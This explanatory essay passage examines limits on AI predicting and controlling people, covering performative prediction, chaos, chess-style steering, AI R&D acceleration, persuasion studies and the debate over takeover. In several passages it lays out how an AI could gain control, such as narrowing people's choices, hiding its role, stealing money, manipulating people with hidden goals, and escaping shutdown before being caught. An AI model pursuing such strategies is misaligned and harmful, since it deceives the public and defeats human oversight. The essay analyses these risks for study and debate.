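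An exact forecast of a person's thoughts an hour from now is therefore probably impossible, but a manipulator rarely needs one. Nobody has proved that there is a low limit on how accurately a person's important decisions can be predicted, or measured where that limit would be.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

People, unlike storms, can react to forecasts about them. If epidemiologists predict a winter with many infections and people respond by staying at home, there may be few infections. The forecast would then turn out wrong, although it may have correctly described what would have happened without it. AI Impacts makes a similar point about financial markets, where a pattern that predicts prices tends to disappear once someone finds it and trades on it.

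It might seem that a public forecast can never be right if people react to it. In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon, who also helped to found AI research, showed that this is wrong under some conditions. Suppose that a candidate would get 54% of the vote if polls called the race even, but that some of her supporters stay at home when she looks safe:

result = 54 − ½ × (forecast − 50)

If a pollster publishes a forecast of 54%, voters will react to it and the result will be 52%. A pollster who knows how voters will react can instead publish 52.7%, which will match the result.

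Simon's proof is general. At a forecast of 0%, the result cannot be lower than the forecast, and at 100% it cannot be higher. If the result changes smoothly as the forecast changes, at least one forecast from 0% to 100% must therefore equal its result. The proof does not hold if the result can jump. For example, every possible forecast is wrong if the candidate gets 48% whenever the forecast is 50% or more, because her supporters relax, and 52% whenever it is lower, because they panic.

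The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but to find it the pollster must know how voters will react to it. A more intelligent AI could estimate their reaction better, though it would have only a few comparable elections to learn from. It could also avoid the problem by keeping its forecast secret, but only until it acts on the forecast in a way that others can see, as a trader does by buying.

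Sometimes any of several forecasts would come true if people believed it. When everyone believes a prediction that a bank will fail, depositors withdraw their money and it fails, but the same bank may survive if everyone believes it is safe. A forecaster trusted that much could choose which prediction came true, so people's reactions can also give the forecaster power.

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave a mathematical account of this problem for machine learning, which they called performative prediction. Consider a lender that charges higher interest when it predicts more defaults, which makes loans harder to repay:

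default rate = 4% + ½ × predicted rate

The lender starts by predicting a 4% default rate, and 6% of borrowers default. It retrains its model, predicts 6% and sees 7%, then predicts 7% and sees 7.5%. The predictions approach 8%, where they would match the result. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges like this if the default rate reacts weakly enough to the prediction and some technical conditions hold. In this example, each extra percentage point in the prediction has to add less than one point to the default rate. With a stronger reaction, the lender could keep retraining indefinitely without its predictions ever matching the result.

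They also showed that the predictions a system settles on may not be the ones with the smallest errors. At 8%, the lender's forecast is perfectly calibrated and its Brier score is 0.074. If the lender predicted 0% for everyone, 4% would default, so the forecast would be wrong, but its Brier score would improve to 0.04 because there would be fewer defaults to miss. A system designed only to minimise error can therefore lower it by changing how people behave instead of by understanding them.

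### A predictor inside the world

Even a forecaster that hides its predictions from voters can't hide them from itself. Suppose a machine answers questions by turning on a green light for yes or a red light for no, and someone asks it, "Will you answer this question with your red light?" Answering yes turns on the green light, and answering no turns on the red one, so both answers are false however intelligent the machine is.

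The physicist David Wolpert turned this kind of reasoning into theorems about physical devices, in papers published in 2001 and 2008. He proved that no device inside a universe can correctly answer every question about that universe. The proofs do not depend on chaos or quantum physics, and they would hold even for an infinitely fast computer. They also cover observation and control, so no general-purpose controller can be infallible. This limit is the firmest mathematically, and it applies to Laplace's intelligence if that intelligence is part of the world.

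Wolpert also proved that two devices cannot both be infallible about each other if their questions can vary independently. For example, if one AI has to predict a second AI's answer, and the second has to say the opposite of whatever the first predicts, they cannot both succeed.

However, the theorems guarantee only that a predictor will fail on at least one question, which could be as contrived as the one about the red light. It need not fail often, or on anything that matters. An AI could be right about every election for a century without contradicting the theorems. They are also consistent with an AI predicting humans extremely well while humans cannot predict the AI.

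Computing time is a more practical limit. A forecast has to be ready before the event, and a computer that tried to simulate every atom on Earth would have to simulate its own atoms too. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries away without calculating every moment in between, because planetary motion allows a shortcut. Some other processes may have no shortcut, and the only way to learn their result would be to work through every step. Better algorithms can provide shortcuts that people have missed, but nobody knows how many remain to be found in human affairs.

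### Winning without predicting the moves

An AI may not need detailed predictions to control behaviour, so these limits do not establish how much it could control. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that interventions based on a theory that predicts poorly will probably fail. The best-known reply to this argument uses chess as an example.

In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider a match against the chess engine Stockfish. A human player can't predict Stockfish's moves without being at least as good at chess, but anyone can predict that it will win. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that people could likewise predict that a very capable AI would succeed in the real world, even though its actions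 would be hard to foresee.

Their example is about people predicting the engine, but it also works in reverse. Stockfish can win without predicting which move its opponent will make. It searches for moves that leave it in a good position against any strong reply, then calculates again after the opponent moves. An opponent who picked moves at random would be completely unpredictable but would still lose badly, because nearly all random moves in chess are mistakes. In rock, paper, scissors, random choices guarantee an even contest. Inherently unpredictable behaviour therefore protects people only in situations like rock, paper, scissors.

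Frequent correction also weakens the limit from chaos. In the temperature example, an error of 0.1 degrees made the forecast useless after 7.5 days. If a controller measured again every day and could push the system back each time, the error would never grow much above 0.16 degrees (0.1 × 2^(1/1.5)). The controller would only have to predict one day ahead, however long it had to keep control. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that tiny, well-timed nudges can hold some chaotic systems on a regular path, because these systems amplify small corrections as well as small errors.

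According to AI Impacts, the controller has to act faster than the errors grow, and its signals have to be of the same kind as the disturbances. If atomic randomness in the brain affects behaviour, complete control would require precise inputs among the atoms inside someone's head, but words and images might be enough if the randomness averages out before it affects behaviour.

Chess suits this kind of steering unusually well. Stockfish has complete information about the board and the rules, and it gets a turn after every move by its opponent, who can't add pieces or get outside help. Winning is also a broad target, because a huge number of different games end in checkmate. Making a good player put a particular knight on a particular square at move 23 would be much harder. Skill alone is also not enough, since even a perfect player can't win with only a king left.

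The argument therefore holds best when the AI has frequent feedback, plenty of resources and a broad goal it can reach in many ways, such as making money, gaining access to computers or staying switched on. It is weaker for a narrow goal, such as getting a particular minister to sign a particular law on Friday, and weaker still if the AI gets only one attempt. It fails where chance alone decides the outcome, as at a fair roulette wheel, unless the AI can do something other than bet.

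The AI may well be able to change its surroundings to make them more predictable. A farmer who cannot forecast hail can build a greenhouse. Because a train runs on rails, its route is far easier to predict than a car's, even without a theory of how drivers behave. Xu and colleagues give a subtler example. An extra road can worsen congestion, and planners who understand why can reduce congestion by closing the right roads, without having to predict any single driver's journey.

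The same approach works on people. A website that replaces an open question with two buttons, one of them large and already selected, makes its users' behaviour easier to predict. A company that schedules its workers' every minute can predict their location more accurately than any psychologist could. An AI that ran many such systems could gain a lot of control even if its predictions were ordinary.

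An AI could make people more predictable by narrowing their choices, but that takes money, time and authority that intelligence alone does not supply. People also notice when they have fewer choices. Workers can strike, customers can leave and governments can pass laws, so an AI that makes individuals more predictable may make their collective response less so. It could try to prevent that response by acting slowly, hiding its part in the changes or offering people something they want in return. An AI that already controlled the police and the food supply would have less need to do this, but its power would then come mostly from that control rather than from its intelligence.

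## How fast the gap is closing, and who disagrees

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. On 1 December, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access. Even so, no model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

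AI has improved much more slowly at predicting individuals. In Huang and colleagues' personality test, the best of the 20 models beat the much older GPT-4.1 by less than three percentage points.

### Why checkable answers speed up training

Developers have made LLMs much better at mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning, which works roughly like this:

1. The model attempts a problem many times.
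2. A program checks each attempt, for example by running the code or verifying the proof.
3. Training adjusts the model to make whatever it did in the successful attempts more likely.
4. The developers repeat this with other problems, including harder ones.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that the method is harder to apply when success is not clearly defined or is slow to confirm, such as when choosing a new research direction.

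Persuasion has both problems, and the measurements are noisy as well. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new way of arguing moves people 1 point further than the old one, on a scale from 0 to 100. People's responses typically vary by 20 points, so even if the two methods are equally good, chance will produce a gap between them:

typical chance gap = 20 × √(2 ÷ number of people who hear each method)

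To bring this down to half a point, the developer needs 3,200 people for each method. At the $2.39 per conversation that Chen's team paid on Prolific, the comparison costs about $15,000. It also measures opinions only straight after the conversation. To find out whether the effect lasts a month, the developer has to wait a month, and some people may not come back. A proof checker, by contrast, can establish whether a single attempt at a proof is correct.

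But some facts about people are quick to check. A social media company knows within seconds whether someone clicked, which is why feeds are so well tuned to engagement. Old survey answers can also be used to check predictions, and Chiron's developers trained it on records of this kind. World events fall in between, because their outcomes eventually become clear, but a single election can't show whether 70% was the right forecast.

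A developer can also replace real reactions with a second model's predictions, as Hackenburg's team did to choose between replies. The persuading model may then learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes and write replies that score well but don't convince anyone. Checking for this requires more conversations with real people.

### The evidence on pace

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent staff to Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. They had access to internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

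The main published measure is a company version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI's contribution to the research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

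Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the data on public models alone could reflect a single jump, and that only the data on unreleased models rule this out. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers the central finding significant but notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

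If overall progress has doubled, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more. Some of the progress comes from using more computing power to train models, which AI assistance doesn't directly increase. So improvements in methods must be arriving perhaps two to three times as fast. These improvements in turn depend on both labour and experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally:

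pace of improvement = √(labour × experiments)

Doing research two to three times as fast with the same number of experiments takes four to nine times as much labour. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at that pace, so Cotra roughly guesses that AI now makes researchers about ten times as productive. Anthropic staff informally report a figure of about 12 times. If the acceleration causes further acceleration, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

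The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts mainly because of METR's estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, even the member who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks, which would presumably include forecasting elections and winning arguments.

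Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts like these rely too much on benchmarks. Naam compares estimates of the longest tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a person. The estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those based on OpenAI's internal data, and 41 times as long as those based on Google's. Real work is messier than a benchmark, and in Naam's comparison the difference between the benchmark estimates and the companies' data is growing.

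However, people who expected slow progress have made poor predictions lately. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with AI progress over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most, while AI company leaders had been a little too optimistic. Todd says it would have been fairly accurate to assume that whatever the leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months.

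### How much should carry over to people

METR has also tested tasks that depend on judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's measure of the length of task AI can complete, which had been doubling every four months, to include more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America, METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations designed by models and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

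In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. These tests involved research, but devising a strategy to change public opinion across a country is at least as open-ended.

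Forecasting is the best evidence on the other side. Forecasting questions take a long time to resolve, yet the best team of bots almost caught up with Metaculus's professional forecasters in little more than a year. Much of this progress probably came from abilities such as searching, reading and keeping track of evidence, which developers had improved for other reasons. In Hu and colleagues' tests, models with more general knowledge were also better at predicting how populations behave.

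So the carry-over probably depends on what limits the AI. Better search and reasoning will help if a system misses relevant news, but not if it needs a fact that nobody recorded, such as that a neighbour got a child ready for school.

AI could also speed up research on human behaviour. In Cotra's formula, ten times as much labour with the same number of experiments makes progress about three times as fast (√10 ≈ 3.2). But the formula assumes that enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of experiments, which seems wrong for questions about how long an effect lasts. Hackenburg's team waited five to ten months to learn that most of their AI's effect on opinions had faded, and more analysts would not have shortened the wait. Simulated participants could replace some experiments, although for now they are better at predicting the direction of effects than the size.

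Progress on checkable tasks could also improve predictions of people indirectly. An AI that can break into company networks can read private messages, medical records and location histories, which contain some of the information that survey-based predictions lack. With this information, it would predict people better without understanding them any better. An AI assistant with permission to read someone's email could get some of the same information without breaking in.

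### How much room there is above the best humans

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI is a transformative technology like electricity and the internet, and that people should not think of it as something like a separate species. They also made the testable prediction that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" (as quoted by a commenter on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil) at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predicted the same about persuading people to act against their own interests.

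This makes most sense if trained people are already close to the best anyone could do. In forecasting, that would mean most of a superforecaster's remaining error is irreducible.

The forecasting half of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction still holds, but only just, because the best AI systems now match the best humans but haven't clearly passed them. The strongest human opponents in the prediction are teams with tools, and they have had little chance to compete on ForecastBench. But AI was far behind when Narayanan and Kapoor made the prediction, and it will soon be wrong if AI forecasting keeps improving at close to last year's pace. If AI instead stays level with the best humans for several years while improving at other things, that will be good evidence of a ceiling on forecasting.

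A tie between AI and human forecasters is hard to interpret because forecasting tests mostly rank forecasters against one another. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, two AI systems estimated the chance of an event at 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated it at 5–10%. All three may have found the best possible estimate or missed the same thing.

The half about persuasion is harder to judge. AI has beaten world-champion debaters at changing opinions, but persuading someone to change their opinion of a policy or sign a petition doesn't usually harm them. Some experiments come closer to showing harm. In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, an AI with a hidden goal roughly doubled how often people chose a harmful option, though the choices were imaginary. LLMs have also persuaded quiz takers to give wrong answers that cost them real money, and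 did so more successfully than human persuaders who stood to earn a bonus.

That is evidence against the prediction, but the stakes were small and the human persuaders were not professionals. A fair test would compare how well AI and experienced fraudsters can persuade people to empty their savings accounts, but no ethics committee would allow it. Police records of AI-run scams may eventually provide better evidence than any experiment.

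When Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, placed AI between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion, it was on a scale of four rough levels:

- the typical person
- the typical professional at their own job, such as a salesperson making sales
- the best humans, such as Henry Kissinger at diplomacy or Bill Clinton in face-to-face political conversation
- persuasion that is meaningfully better than theirs in several important ways

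Linch is moderately uncertain about this placing, and adds that people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or hacking. The true level may be higher, because published studies lag behind the newest models and researchers have practical and ethical reasons not to test the full extent of a model's abilities.

The examples at the third level also had advantages besides skill. Kissinger spoke for the United States, and Clinton could meet people in person. An AI could choose words as well as either of them and still persuade fewer people until someone gave it comparable authority.

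Opinions differ on whether anyone could do much better than the best humans. A commenter on the LessWrong post *slightly super persuasion will do* suggests that evolution worked hard on persuasion, because it helped our ancestors to reproduce, and hardly at all on mathematics. Superhuman mathematics should therefore arrive long before superhuman persuasion. (The commenter then has doubts, since LLMs already seem fairly persuasive.)

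On the other hand, individual humans are specialists. A cult leader may have extraordinary influence over a few hundred followers but seem ridiculous to everyone else. An AI that mastered the methods of many such people, and knew which to use on whom, could outdo all of them without inventing any new methods. Knowing which to use on whom is the difficult part, because personalisation has added so little in the largest experiments.

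### How much advantage is enough

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could defeat humanity without being all-powerful. It would only have to beat the people trying to stop it at enough of the things that decide the outcome. On this view, it matters little whether AI could ever predict a person's every choice or persuade everybody.

One reason to take this seriously is that an AI can use its strengths to make up for its weaknesses. If it can break into computers, it may be able to steal money and pay people for ordinary work, which most will do without being manipulated. If it can persuade only one person in a thousand to help it knowingly, it can run many copies of itself and talk to a million people.

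Small advantages also add up over many contests. Suppose an AI competes with a rival for contracts and has a 55% chance of winning each one. Even without knowing which ones it will win, it will win a majority of 101 contracts about 84% of the time and a majority of 1,001 more than 99.9% of the time.

But the sum assumes that the contests are independent, that the rival never adapts and that no single defeat is fatal. Casinos throw out card counters, whose edge is much smaller than this, as soon as they notice them. An AI that people could switch off might likewise lose everything through one mistake. Even a large advantage might therefore not be enough unless the AI could hide what it was doing, or make itself impossible to stop, before it was caught. With either ability, a modest advantage could be enough.

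Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who treat obstacles in society as irrelevant because they assume "superintelligence is all powerful". They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They think trials can and should become faster, and they want society to put much more effort into resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

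This is a strong objection to the idea that an AI could get its way just by being clever. It is weaker against Yudkowsky and Soares, because many of these obstacles hold back only people who obey the rules. Scammers, for example, don't wait for regulatory approval as drug companies must. Other obstacles, such as the time it takes to build a factory or the chance that a stranger will ignore a message, affect everyone.

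The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that there are strict limits on how fast it can progress. It also rejects the idea that people can be safe by keeping AI under control without ensuring it has the right goals. The two sides could agree on every persuasion result so far and still disagree about this, because they have different expectations of how capable AI will become. An organisation that keeps offline backups and requires two people to approve large payments is well protected against an AI slightly better than its staff at deception. It is less clear how long those measures would work against an AI that knew the backup plan and was better than the staff at everything.
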